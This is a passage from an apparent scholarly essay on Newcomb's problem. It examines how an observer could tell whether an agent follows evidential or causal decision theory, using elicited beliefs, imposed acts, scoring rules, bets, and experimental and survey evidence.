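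Their theorem gives the axioms under which this works for a whole group of players. Rescaling all the payoffs mustn't change a player's choice, and small changes in the gains mustn't reverse a strict preference. A player who is willing to defect must strictly prefer defecting if the gains from it rise. If she makes the same choice in two games, she must also make it in any game whose gains lie between those of the two. The last axiom requires players who defect more readily to respond more to the gain from exploiting a cooperator.

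An observer could also suspect that people cooperate because they care about others. In the *Supplement to "Magical Thinking"* (2016), Daley and Sadowski show that their model is logically distinct from standard models of altruism, dislike of inequality and reciprocity.

Daley and Sadowski acknowledge that magical thinking and evidential reasoning are observationally equivalent in these games. A player with an α of 0.2 may believe that her choice influences her opponent's, or she may believe that the two of them think alike and treat her choice as evidence of what her opponent will do. Daley and Sadowski call the behavior magical thinking because they assume from the start that it is a mistake about influence. The number α therefore measures D, and interpreting it as magical thinking presupposes a causal rule.

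Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues explicitly make the same assumption. They treat whatever an agent chooses to do as an intervention, so their theorem can't show whether the agent also treats it as one.

### Inferring a model from success

An observer might try to avoid assumptions about how an agent reasons by looking at how well it performs. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. The observer changes the environment gradually, notes when the agent's best decision changes, and infers the model from these points, much as one could infer D from a switch point. The closer the agent's decisions are to optimal, the more accurate the recovered model is.

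This theorem can't settle whether a Newcomb player believes that the choice of boxes affects their contents. It assumes no such effect, because it covers only decisions that don't affect the environment. It also requires the best decision to depend on the state of the environment, but if the choice has no influence, taking both boxes pays more in causal terms whatever the contents. The probability the player assigns to the box being full therefore can't be inferred from the player's decisions. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that extends the result to decisions that do affect the environment.

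Richens and Everitt also define success causally in their theorem, scoring a decision by what would follow from intervening to make it. By that standard, an agent that takes one box without influencing the contents always loses T. By average winnings, that agent would do better than one that takes both.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, recover a different kind of model, which gives the probability that each action leads from one state to another. They give the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. If the agent is competent, its choice is evidence of which way is more likely to succeed. They don't assume that the agent satisfies any axioms of rationality.

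The more complex the goals the agent can handle, the more the observer can learn from its behavior. If the agent can pursue goals with up to 101 successive steps and succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent, the observer can estimate a transition probability of 0.5 to within about 0.075. But Richens and colleagues prove that if the agent is good only at goals that succeed or fail with its next action, the observer can't usefully narrow down these probabilities from its behavior.

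Their theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment. A Newcomb player who saw the whole state would know what was in the opaque box. If she also believed her choice couldn't change the contents, the choice would give her no further evidence about them, and EDT and CDT would both recommend taking both boxes. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of the state.

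Both theorems recover a model of the real environment, because an agent with a badly mistaken model wouldn't do well enough to meet their conditions. This makes them less useful when a player's causal beliefs may be false. A player who wrongly thinks a trapdoor will empty the box takes one box for a causal reason, and the observer needs to know about her mistake. Halpern and Piermont's method can reveal such beliefs, because it requires only that the agent's preferences be consistent.

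### Comparing free and imposed acts

Halpern and Piermont also calculate expected utility by intervening in a causal model. Whether this presupposes CDT depends on who performs the intervention.

Suppose a machine moves the player's hand to one box, and its settings have nothing to do with her disposition. An evidential agent that knows this learns nothing about her disposition from what the machine makes her take. Unless it thinks the taking itself affects the contents, it expects the box to be full as often as it would if the machine had made her take both. A causal agent with the same beliefs agrees. For acts that somebody else imposes in this way, Halpern and Piermont's formula therefore usually describes evidential agents as well as causal ones. (An exception is an agent that is unsure of the chances, as in Schwarz's smoking example, because even an outside intervention can then be evidence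 of something it doesn't cause.)

The method does become circular if the observer counts the agent's own choice of one box as an intervention. An evidential agent that trusts a 99% accurate predictor is already 99% sure that a box it freely takes alone is full, so it would pay up to $10,000 to have the box filled as well. The agent that believes in influence would pay the same amount, so the observer would conclude that the evidential agent also thought its choice filled the box.

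Specifying the background case prevents this mistake. If the case specifies that the box is empty, an evidential agent can't treat the choice as evidence that the box is full. If the agent sees no influence, it strictly prefers to have the box filled.

The most informative comparison is between an agent's own choices and its ranking of the same acts when someone else imposes them. Suppose the predictor is right about free choices 99% of the time.

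| Agent | Freely takes one box | Prefers an imposed single box |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential, sees no influence | Until T reaches $980,000 | Never |
| Causal, sees no influence | Never | Never |
| Causal, certain that taking the boxes influences the forecast | Until T reaches $980,000 | Until T reaches $980,000 |
| Causal in Spohn's sense, with a decision that precedes the forecast | Until T reaches $980,000 | Never |

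The agent's preferences between imposed acts show how much difference it thinks the physical taking makes. If it freely takes one box at $1,000 but would rather have somebody impose both, we can rule out the most familiar causal explanation of its one-boxing, which is that it thinks the taking fills the box.

Treating free and imposed acts differently doesn't rule out every causal explanation. Spohn's agent does so because it thinks its decision influences the forecast and an imposed act bypasses that decision. An agent that follows functional decision theory would give the same answers. So would a causal agent that takes one box because it may be the predictor's simulation, if it thinks only real players have their boxes imposed on them.

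The observer also has to be careful about how the agent expresses its ranking. If the agent decides which act the machine will impose, that decision is a free choice that the predictor may have foreseen. An evidential agent might then ask the machine to make it take one box, for the same reason it would take one box without the machine.

To avoid this, the observer could toss a coin to assign the boxes and ask the agent how much it would sell its place in the game for. The predictor must not have foreseen the coin toss, and must have forecast what the player would have done without it. If T is $1,000 and half of all players are one-boxers, an agent that sees no influence should ask for $500,000 when the coin assigns it one box and $501,000 when the coin assigns it both. An agent that is certain of influence should ask for $990,000 and $11,000 respectively. The price can't affect the assignment,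 so it doesn't matter which of the two rules the agent follows.

People seldom make choices like these. Records of behavior mostly cover acts that people chose themselves, which are the acts on which EDT and CDT disagree. Clinical trials impose acts at random, but patients rarely get to say which assignment they would prefer or to put a price on each. Even a central bank, which seems to intervene on interest rates, usually sets them in response to the economy, so a bank that follows EDT could treat its own decision as evidence about the economy.

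Conditional interventions are even rarer. To carry out the comparison for a two-boxing player whose box is empty, somebody would have to know what the player was about to take and what was in the box, then change one or both. Nobody in Newcomb's problem can do this. An observer can describe the comparison and ask which action the agent would prefer, but the answer describes a hypothetical choice. Halpern and Piermont's theorem applies to such answers only if they match what the agent would really choose.

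## Which measured beliefs would identify the rule

An observer who can't impose acts on an agent can still ask it for probabilities. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) credit the economist Charles Manski with the point that researchers often can't tell one model of choice from another without data on what people expect. Newcomb's problem is an extreme case, because EDT and CDT can fit the same choices at every value of the sure sum T.

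Suppose the agent is certain that it is the real player. EDT recommends taking one box when D_E is above T/M, and CDT recommends it when D_C is above T/M. A choice therefore distinguishes the two rules only if the agent's measured beliefs put D_E and D_C on opposite sides of T/M.

| Measured beliefs | EDT recommends | CDT recommends | If the agent takes one box | If it takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
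| D_E and D_C both above T/M | one | one | fits both rules | fits neither |
| D_E and D_C both below T/M | both | both | fits neither | fits both rules |
| Only D_E above T/M | one | both | EDT | CDT |
| Only D_C above T/M | both | one | CDT | EDT |

An agent would need unusual beliefs to fit the last row. It might think that a trickster usually fills the box for people inclined to take both, but that a trapdoor then empties it half the time if they actually take both. Its D_C would be positive and its D_E negative.

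The observer only needs to know whether D_E and D_C are each above or below T/M. If D_E is 0.98 and D_C is 0, the best sure sum to offer is $490,000, because either measurement could then be wrong by almost 0.49 without changing the verdict. At the usual $1,000, an error of just over 0.001 in D_C would change it. Danz and colleagues had people report probabilities on a slider that moved in steps of 0.01, which is too coarse to detect such an error.

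Raising T step by step gives a stronger test. Suppose an agent's answers imply a D_E of 0.6 and a D_C of 0.1. It should then switch to taking both boxes when T reaches $600,000 if it follows EDT, or $100,000 if it follows CDT. If it switches at $350,000, either its answers are wrong or it follows some other rule.

### Five agents and three questions

The observer can ask an agent three questions before it decides:

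- How likely is the opaque box to be full if you take one box, and how likely if you take both?
- How likely is it to be full if an outside device fixes what you take, after the prediction and in a way the predictor couldn't foresee?
- How likely is it that you are the predictor's simulation?

The two answers to the first question differ by D_E. If an agent is certain it is real, the two answers to the second question usually differ by D_C.

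The table below gives the answers of five agents, plus a causal agent that doubts the predictor. The payoffs are the usual ones, and half of all players take one box. Each agent considers itself typical and hasn't yet decided. Four of them think the predictor is 99% accurate, while the two doubters are sure it fills the box at random half the time. The agent that may be a simulation thinks the predictor copies the simulation's choice but makes a mistake 1% of the time when filling the box.

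| Agent | Choice | Full box given one / both | Full box if a device fixes one / both | Chance of being the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard evidential | one | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 |
| Doubting evidential | both | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 |
| Standard causal | both | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 |
| Causal, believes in backward influence | one | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0 |
| Causal, may be the simulation | one | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 |
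| Doubting causal | both | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 |

A device that acts after the prediction can move only the real player's hand, so the agent that may be a simulation answers the question about the device as if it were the real player.

Varying T wouldn't help here, because all three one-boxers switch at $980,000 and none of the three two-boxers takes one box at any positive T. But the questions distinguish all but one of the pairs that choose alike.

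| Two agents that choose alike | Question that separates them |
|---|---|
| Standard evidential and causal believer in influence | The device |
| Standard evidential and causal possible simulation | The simulation |
| Causal believer in influence and causal possible simulation | The device or the simulation |
| Doubting evidential and standard causal | The box given each act |
| Standard causal and doubting causal | The box given each act |
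| Doubting evidential and doubting causal | None |

The observer can't tell which rule the doubting causal agent follows, because the agent's D_E and D_C are both 0, so no sure sum lies between them. The observer would first have to change the agent's beliefs by showing it a record of forecasts that addresses its particular doubt. If the agent's D_E then rose while its answers about the device stayed equal, its next choice would show which rule it followed.

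Telling two agents apart doesn't always identify their rules either. An evidential agent that believed in backward influence, or thought it might be the simulation, would give the same answers as a causal agent with the same belief and take one box at the same stakes. Only one pattern in the table identifies the rule, the one in which the agent trusts the predictor, expects the device to make no difference and is certain that it is real. If the observer is considering only EDT and CDT, an agent with those beliefs follows EDT if it takes one box and CDT if it takes both.

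The observer should look at the difference between the agent's two answers about the device and ignore how high both are. An agent that has already decided to take one box will think the predictor probably foresaw this, so it will put the probability of a full box at about 0.99 whichever act the device fixes.

### Paying for accurate answers

A false answer costs an agent nothing unless some payment depends on it. A scoring rule pays an agent according to the probability it states and what then happens. The rule is strictly proper if only a truthful answer maximizes the expected payment. The quadratic rule, which Glenn Brier published in 1950, pays these amounts for a stated probability q:

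1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens

1 − q² if it doesn't

If the agent's real probability is p and it states q, it expects p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²). As the lecture slides *07 Beliefs* show, the derivative with respect to q is 2p(1 − q) − 2(1 − p)q, which is zero only when q equals p. Stating q instead of p lowers this expected value by (p − q)². Savage worked on the general theory of such scoring rules in 1971.

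Under the quadratic rule, an agent that values every extra dollar equally does best by reporting its true belief. A risk-averse agent would instead move its answers toward 0.5, to reduce the gap between the two payments. The binarized scoring rule avoids this by using the same formula to set the agent's chance of winning a fixed prize. Any agent that wants to win the prize then maximizes its chance by reporting its true belief.

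Danz and colleagues tested whether people behave that way. They told students the probability that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, and asked them to report that probability for a chance at $8. Any other report was therefore false. When the probability was 0.8, an honest report won 96% of the time if the urn was red and 36% if it was blue, or 84% overall. A report of 0.7 won 91% of the time if the urn was red and 51% if it was blue, or 83% overall.

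When students saw these chances of winning, 41.5% of their reports were false, compared with 21.7% when they learned only that accurate reports gave them the best chance. Students in another group didn't see the chances beforehand, but after each round they saw what they had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Students who saw the chances also tended to err toward 0.5, which lowers the overall chance of winning only slightly and makes winning much more likely if the less likely urn turns up.

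Errors like these can change the explanation of a choice. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of why men enter competitions more often than women. When they hid the chances of winning, men were more overconfident than women, which helped explain the difference in entry. When they showed the chances, the confidence gap disappeared, but men still competed more. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports.

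In Newcomb's problem, reports that lean moderately toward 0.5 do little harm if the observer sets T well. False reports in the urn experiment were off by 0.167 on average. If an agent that believes 0.99 and 0.01 reports 0.82 and 0.18, its measured D_E drops from 0.98 to 0.64, which is still above the 0.49 needed at T = $490,000. But some students said they had stayed at or near 0.5 because this gave them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was. A standard causal agent that did the same would look like one that doubted the predictor.

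Scoring rules also can't make an agent careful about very small probabilities. Misreporting a probability by 0.002 could change the verdict at the usual stakes, but it lowers the chance of winning the prize by only four in a million. This is another reason to raise T.

### Bets that change the choice

The observer can pay for accurate answers about the device by running it in a few games, picked at random after the forecasts, and scoring the answers only in those games. Paying for answers about the agent's free acts is harder. The usual tool is a conditional bet, which the observer calls off and refunds if the agent doesn't perform the act. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the box is full, costs x, and counts only if the agent takes one box. The agent expects to gain

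P(one) · [P(F | one) − x]

The highest price the agent should pay is therefore P(F | one), however likely it is to take one box. But if it is certain to take both boxes, buying the ticket has an expected value of zero at any price, so the agent can misstate P(F | one) without losing money.

A conditional bet can also mislead if the agent decides on it at the same time as the boxes. Suppose a ticket costs $9 and pays $10 if the box is full, and the agent is choosing whether to take one box with the ticket or without it. An evidential agent that trusts the predictor expects $9.90 from the ticket and buys it. A causal agent uses its unconditional credence that the box is full, so if that credence is 0.5, it expects $5 and refuses. Its refusal would look like doubt about the predictor, even though both agents put P(F | one) at 0.99. The observer can avoid this by offering the ticket after the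 agent has taken its box but before anyone opens it. The causal agent will then pay up to $9.90. This method measures the agent's credence only for the act it performed.

A bet on the prediction also changes what an act is worth. Suppose the observer gives a causal agent a ticket that pays $10,000 if the prediction is right. The agent thinks the box is 60% likely to be full and that its choice can't affect this. It therefore expects a 60% chance of winning if it takes one box and a 40% chance if it takes both. One-boxing adds $2,000 to the ticket's expected value and gives up the sure $1,000, so the agent takes one box. Without the ticket, it would have taken both. An evidential agent expects a 99% chance of winning either way, so the ticket doesn't affect its choice.

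With a $10 ticket, the causal agent would gain only $2 by taking one box, too little to change its choice. But small prizes give weak incentives to answer accurately. Under the quadratic rule with a $10 prize, an answer that is off by 0.1 costs the agent 10 cents.

The observer could instead ask the agent to bet on a stranger's box. This bet doesn't affect what the agent wins in its own game, and the agent has a reason to answer accurately for both acts, since some strangers will perform each. However, the agent may think the predictor predicts strangers better than it predicts the agent. The philosophy student on the game show, for example, could have bet heavily on other people's boxes while knowing that her own was empty. The strangers should therefore resemble the agent in whatever ways the agent thinks affect the predictor's accuracy.

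### Whether a deliberating agent has credences about its own act

Some philosophers argue that an agent can't assign probabilities to its own options while choosing between them. Spohn wrote in 1977 that probably anyone would find such probabilities absurd. He argued that they have no use, because a decision maker picks the act it likes best however probable that act is.

*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) also argues, using a bet, that you shouldn't have a credence about your own choice that serves as a betting rate. Suppose you prefer red wine to white, and someone offers you a bet that pays $10 if you choose red. You should pay any price below $10, since you can choose red and collect. If your credence equals your betting rate, you must then be certain that you will choose red. Levi thinks white is then no longer an option for you, which leaves a theory of rational choice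 with nothing to rule out.

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, replies that credences and betting rates can differ. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars for it. He also points out that you can be certain you will choose rationally without yet knowing which choice is rational, and that you can be certain you won't order white wine even though you are able to order it. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), also criticizes the argument from betting rates.

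Joyce agrees with Levi that it would be absurd to favor an act because one is likely to perform it. But in a passage quoted in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), he says this is no reason to ban probabilities for one's own acts, since an act's expected utility doesn't depend on how likely the act is.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think much of the dispute is about words. The philosopher Frank Ramsey measured beliefs by the bets a person would accept. A bet on your own act adds a prize to that act, so it reveals which prizes you prefer, not how likely you think the act is. By Ramsey's method, you have no credence about what you are about to do. But one could easily extend the method. Liu and Price imagine an agent whose digital assistant keeps forecasting what the agent will do. If we count the assistant's probabilities as the agent's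 credences wherever the agent has none of its own, the agent has credences about its own acts too.

Measuring D_E doesn't require settling this, because D_E depends on how likely a full box is given each act, and Levi objects only to unconditional probabilities for the acts themselves. Ramsey noted that one can have a degree of belief in q given p without a definite degree of belief in p. Without a probability for the act, P(F | one) can't be defined as P(F and one) divided by P(one), but Hájek prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic anyway.

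He raises a more serious problem, which is that such gaps spread. If his wife will be worried exactly when he goes to Iraq, and he has no credence that he will go, then he can't have one that she will be worried. A Newcomb player who trusts a 99% accurate predictor is in the same position, because for her

P(F) = 0.01 + 0.98 · P(one)

If she has no value for P(one), she has no probability that the box is full. Hájek argues that CDT therefore needs credences about acts, because an agent without them may have no credences in the dependency hypotheses.

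In the standard problem, this affects only how the player divides her credence between "fixed full" and "fixed empty", and neither counts toward D_C. She can still say that the device would make no difference, even if she can't say how likely the box is to be full. The observer should therefore ask her directly whether it would make a difference. The effect matters much more in Bostrom's version with two forecasters, where a causal agent's D_C equals its own probability of taking both boxes. If Levi is right, that agent has no D_C to measure until it has decided.

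The dispute also affects when to ask a player about her own act. In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price point out that if someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you think about the weather, not your state of mind. Similarly, asking a player how likely she is to take one box may lead her to decide. They compare deliberating to updating on new evidence. Miss Marple was 75% sure that the butler did it, but she learned something at lunch and is now pacing the garden, working out what it means. It would be misleading to report that she is still 75% sure. It is therefore best to ask a player about her own act before she starts deliberating or after she has finished.

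### Other objections to reported beliefs

An observer who asks what *would* be in the box if the agent took only that box reopens the dispute about causation. Dummett accepted that, after taking one box, he might be entitled to say that he would have got more by taking both. According to Price and Liu, he thought this was only a remark about how we use such sentences. An agent's answer to such a question may therefore reflect how it uses "would" rather than what it expects to happen.

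The question about the device avoids this. The answer is a credence about an event that could happen, and running the device would settle any bets on it. An agent who describes the case as Dummett did in 1954 and one who describes it as he did in 1964 should therefore give the same answer if they expect the same results. Price and Liu would still ask why anyone should care about these results when choosing freely. But the observer only wants to know which quantity the agent acts on, and can find that out without deciding which one it ought to act on.

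However, avoiding "would" leaves the three questions unable to distinguish Spohn's causal agent from the standard evidential agent. A device bypasses the earlier decision that Spohn's agent believes in, so both agents give the same answers. The observer would also need to ask when the agent made the decision that settles what it takes. If the agent says it decided before the forecast, its taking one box fits CDT as well as EDT.

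An agent might also think that the predictor foresees what the device will do. The agent would then answer 0.99 and 0.01 to the question about the device without believing in any influence, and the observer would wrongly conclude that it believes in backward causation. Saying that the device is unpredictable isn't enough, because the agent may not believe it. Halpern and Piermont deal with a similar problem by stating the case in which an intervention happens.

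The observer can similarly have an assistant read the forecasts before assigning the boxes. Within each forecast group, the assistant assigns one box to half the people and both boxes to the other half. The forecasts then can't match more than half the assignments, however far ahead the predictor sees. An agent that attributed the match to foresight should now expect the same share of full boxes among people assigned one box as among people assigned both. An agent that suspects a trapdoor should still expect more full boxes among people assigned one. An agent that thinks acts influence forecasts backward in time should doubt that the assistant can carry out the plan.

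Finally, an agent's answers may be rationalizations. A player who took both boxes out of habit might say afterward that the predictor was probably guessing, because this makes her choice sound sensible. Asking about her beliefs before she chooses avoids this, but the question can change her choice. A player who had never thought of simulations might start to wonder whether she is in one. The observer can measure this effect by asking half the players before they choose and the other half after, then comparing the two groups' choices.

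Questions about the box are also less open to rationalization than questions about the player's reasons. She has to think about the predictor and the money to answer them, and a scoring rule can penalize a wrong answer. Her account of why she took both boxes can't be scored this way, because nothing that happens later shows whether it was true.

The switch point is a further check on whether the agent invented her beliefs to justify her choices. To justify a single choice, she needs only to put D on the right side of T/M. But suppose she states her beliefs before she knows which sums the observer will offer, and they imply that she should switch at $600,000 under EDT and at $100,000 under CDT. If she then switches close to $600,000, invented beliefs could match her switch point only through luck or careful planning.

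## Evidence from people and language models

Most experiments on Newcomb's problem record what people choose but not what they believe about the predictor. The oldest figures come from readers of *Scientific American*, who had just read an argument for each side. Most of the first letters favored one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* gives a larger count, in which 483 of 652 replies (about 74%) favored one box. MacCrimmon and Larsson ran the first controlled experiment in 1979, and 17 of their 19 participants took one box. Some of them may have thought their choice influenced the earlier prediction.

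Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, tried to prevent this by making the predictor a computer program, which supposedly forecast each person's choice from an existing database. Of their 40 participants, 26 still took one box. Shafir and Tversky thought nobody had grounds for doing so once backward causation was ruled out. They attributed the choice to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence an outcome without believing they can.

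But an evidential agent that trusted the program would also have taken one box and denied having any influence. Like Daley and Sadowski's "magical thinking", the label rests on the assumption that people should follow CDT.

### Two experiments with opposite majorities

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two online experiments in which participants imagined being on a game show. The host offers the player $1,000. A machine that has made two million predictions without a mistake has already predicted whether the player will take it. If the machine predicted a refusal, the player's bank account already holds an extra $1 million. Refusing the $1,000 therefore corresponds to taking one box.

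For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 343 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 244 who failed attention checks or comprehension questions. Of the 99 who remained, 84 (85%) one-boxed. For the second, they recruited 320 people on Prolific and excluded 228. Of the 92 who remained, only 31 (34%) one-boxed.

Besides changing the platform, the researchers had added a sentence explaining that the machine makes its prediction from information it collects before the show. They had also added comprehension questions about the machine being wrong, where the first experiment had asked only about it being right. They suspect that the questions mattered more, because Shafir and Tversky's program also worked from existing data and most people still took one box. On their account, people tacitly assume that a very strong correlation is causal, but working out what happens when the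 machine is wrong makes it obvious that the million is either there or not, and people then take the thousand.

This may be right, but the researchers didn't ask about causation in either experiment. The extra questions could also have led participants to think that the machine makes mistakes. EDT recommends taking the thousand only if the machine is hardly better than a coin flip, but people earning $1.50 for a survey may not do that calculation. The two platforms may attract different people, and the researchers excluded about 71% of each sample.

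Even a weak causal belief could explain why people take one box. Dilip Ninan argued in 2014 that anyone facing Newcomb's problem should have at least a little credence that their choice influences what is in the boxes, and that CDT then recommends taking one box. Ninan also noted that people don't have the same intuition about medical cases with the same structure, such as the gene that causes both smoking and cancer. This difference would be surprising if people took one box because they followed EDT.

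The researchers also asked participants to imagine waking up the next morning, unable to remember what they had chosen, and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. The answer bears on belief because learning that you refused is better news only if you think the million is sufficiently more likely given that you refused, that is, if your D_E is above T/M. So a standard causal agent that trusts the machine should take the thousand but hope to learn that it refused. Joyce accepts this about himself and other two-boxers.

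| Choice | Prefers to learn that it | First experiment | Second experiment | Rule the answers fit, at face value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | refused | 76 | 30 | EDT, or CDT with a belief in influence |
| Took the thousand | took it | 9 | 56 | Either rule, with doubt about the machine |
| Took the thousand | refused | 6 | 5 | CDT |
| Refused | took it | 8 | 1 | Neither, unless the person has unusual beliefs |

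Only 11 of the 76 people who took the thousand gave the answers that a standard causal agent should give. The researchers conclude that most lay two-boxers don't distinguish what they would like to learn from what they would choose. But if we take the answers literally, the other 65 didn't regard refusing the thousand as good evidence of the million, and EDT would also have recommended that they take it.

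This reading is risky to rely on. The question about news came right after the choice, so people may have been endorsing the choice they had just made. Asking how likely the million was given each choice would have been less open to this problem.

Two-boxers often argue that the contents of the box are already settled, so the researchers also checked whether two-boxers generally tend to discount the past. The researchers asked participants whether they would rather have a pleasant or painful experience in their past or in their future. In the second experiment, similar shares of two-boxers (38%) and one-boxers (42%) showed a bias toward the future.

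### Not knowing the other player's move

Shafir and Tversky also studied the Prisoner's Dilemma. Many of their participants competed when they knew the other player's choice, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it. This violates Savage's sure-thing principle, according to which you should choose an act without knowing whether an event has happened if you would choose it knowing that the event had happened and also knowing that it hadn't.

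An evidential agent could show this pattern. Once it knows the other player's move, its own choice is no longer evidence about that move, so it competes. When it doesn't know the move but thinks the other player probably reasons as it does, it may cooperate. A causal agent that believes its choice doesn't influence the other player's should compete in all three cases. A player who wanted to repay kindness should cooperate after learning that the other player had cooperated, which many of these people didn't do.

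Shafir and Tversky argue that people often don't think through each possibility when they are uncertain. On this view, the participants who cooperated weren't weighing evidence about the other player. An experimenter could test this by asking people what they would do if they knew the other player had competed, and what they would do if they knew the other player had cooperated, just before they choose without knowing which. People who hadn't thought it through should then compete more often. An evidential agent should still cooperate, because it already knew what it would do in each case.

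The second game-show experiment came close to such a test because its comprehension questions led people through more of the possible outcomes before they chose. One-boxing fell sharply, which fits Shafir and Tversky's explanation better than a stable evidential rule, although the other changes to the experiment make this uncertain. Similarly, Neal describes his predictors in detail because he hopes a concrete mechanism will reduce any tendency for uncertainty itself to lead people to take one box.

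### Cold water as a sign of health

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose acts that are signs of a good outcome but don't cause it. They had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercise. The students thought they were in a study of the "psychological and medical aspects of athletics", according to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023). Some heard that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others heard that such people tolerate it less well. The students' tolerance tended to shift in the direction they had heard was the good sign, and they generally denied that this information influenced them.

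This looks like EDT, but a fully self-aware evidential agent would have little reason to do it. If a student knows that she is keeping her arm in the water to get a good result, her endurance is better evidence of her motive than of the condition of her heart. The evidential explanation works only if she doesn't notice what she is doing, which would account for the denials.

She might instead believe that enduring the cold is good for the heart. This could explain why some students held out longer, but few people would think that giving up sooner prolongs life. The design therefore makes a causal belief a poor explanation of the results as a whole.

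A causal agent who wants reassurance is harder to rule out. Keeping her arm in the water may cause her to feel healthier or look healthier to the experimenter, and CDT would recommend keeping it there if the benefit were worth the discomfort. Newcomb's problem avoids this complication by stipulating that the player cares only about money. The students' denials don't help rule out such an agent, because they concern motives and not beliefs about what affects the heart.

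Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, describe this kind of self-deception in terms of causal models. A person intervenes on her own behavior but then treats it as if she had merely observed it and it were evidence about her. They proposed that people can do this only when the situation is vague enough to allow either view, and tested this in four experiments with a dot-tracking task. If they are right, a person's credence that she is intervening depends partly on which answer is more flattering. On Meek and Glymour's account, one-boxers and two-boxers differ in that credence, so an observer would have to measure it in the same situation where the person makes her choice.

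### Whether people treat their choices as interventions

*Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (Hagmayer and Sloman, 2009) reports four experiments. In the first two, participants' choices followed the causal structure behind a scenario rather than the statistical relation between acts and outcomes. The other two showed that people treat choosing an act much as they treat an intervention. Hagmayer and Sloman propose that people choose by using a causal model of their situation, and they discuss exceptions, including self-deception.

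These results seem to favor CDT. If acts and outcomes are equally correlated in two scenarios, and people choose differently depending on what causes the correlation, they aren't going by the correlation alone.

An evidential agent that regards its choice as an intervention will usually choose as a causal agent would. So the more thoroughly people think of their choices as interventions, the less their choices can reveal about which rule they follow.

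Saito and Shimazaki, in *Causal reasoning in decision making*, tested this theory with a design closer to what an observer needs. They varied how common the events were and asked participants for probabilities given a deliberately chosen act, given an intervention, and given a mere observation. For someone facing Newcomb's problem, the probabilities given a chosen act would give D_E, and those given an intervention would give D_C.

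Hagmayer and Sloman's results can be reconciled with the large majorities that took one box in most Newcomb experiments. A causal agent that is 99% sure its choice has no influence will ignore a correlation in most everyday decisions but still give up $1,000 for a chance at $1 million. The Newcomb participants may also have had no clear causal model of the predictor, whereas Hagmayer and Sloman's scenarios had a definite causal structure.

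### What surveys of philosophers show

Philosophers, by contrast, lean toward taking both boxes. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 40% accepted or leaned toward two-boxing and 31% toward one-boxing. The rest were undecided, were unfamiliar with the problem, or held another view. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a post on the blog LessWrong, breaks down the results of an earlier PhilPapers survey and compares them with a 2012 survey of the blog's readers.

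| Group | One box | Two boxes | Other or no answer | Two-boxers among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy undergraduates | 40 | 35 | 142 | 47% |
| Philosophy faculty | 198 | 292 | 441 | 60% |
| Decision theory specialists | 8 | 19 | 4 | 70% |
| LessWrong readers | 726 | 78 | 379 | 10% |

The PhilPapers question was just "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" It didn't specify how accurate the predictor is or how it works. Most philosophers who know the literature will have had the standard version in mind, but students may have imagined quite different predictors.

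The groups also differ in what they have read. Specialists have studied the arguments for CDT, while most LessWrong posts on the subject argue for taking one box or assume that it is right. Several commenters on the post credit Yudkowsky's influence. Such influence could change people's decision rule or their beliefs about the predictor. One commenter thought the problem was a trick until he started to think about AIs that could simulate him accurately. Another would take both boxes because he finds it easier to believe that the predictor has faked the evidence than that it can predict him. An evidential agent that shared his doubt might also take both boxes.

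The post considers another explanation, which is that people hedge. Someone who is unsure which decision theory is correct might take one box because EDT says there is far more at stake. Suppose an agent gives EDT a credence of w and CDT the rest, and weighs what each rule says an act is worth by its credence in that rule. Then

D = w · D_E + (1 − w) · D_C

With a 99% accurate predictor and no belief in influence, this comes to 0.98w. At the usual stakes, the agent takes one box if w is above about 0.00102, the same threshold as for a causal agent's credence in influence. So uncertainty about the rule can lead to the same choice as uncertainty about causation. In a LessWrong poll, however, a majority were at least 99% confident in taking one box. That seems unlike hedging, although people can be very confident that a hedge is wise.

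Most theists in the earlier PhilPapers survey who had an opinion took one box, while atheists favored two. The correlation between atheism and taking two boxes was 0.125 across 655 respondents. A correlation this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it accounts for less than 2% of the variation in answers.

Beliefs about foreknowledge could explain a difference of this size. Someone who thinks God knows the future may find it easier to imagine a predictor that sees the choice itself, as Craig's does. If a theist has 1% credence that her choice affects the forecast, and an atheist has 0.01%, CDT recommends taking one box to the theist and two to the atheist.

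Other beliefs could have the opposite effect. A theist who thinks free choices are unpredictable has a reason to doubt the predictor, and so to take both boxes. Training may also explain part of the correlation, because decision theorists are more likely than other philosophers to be atheists and to take two boxes.

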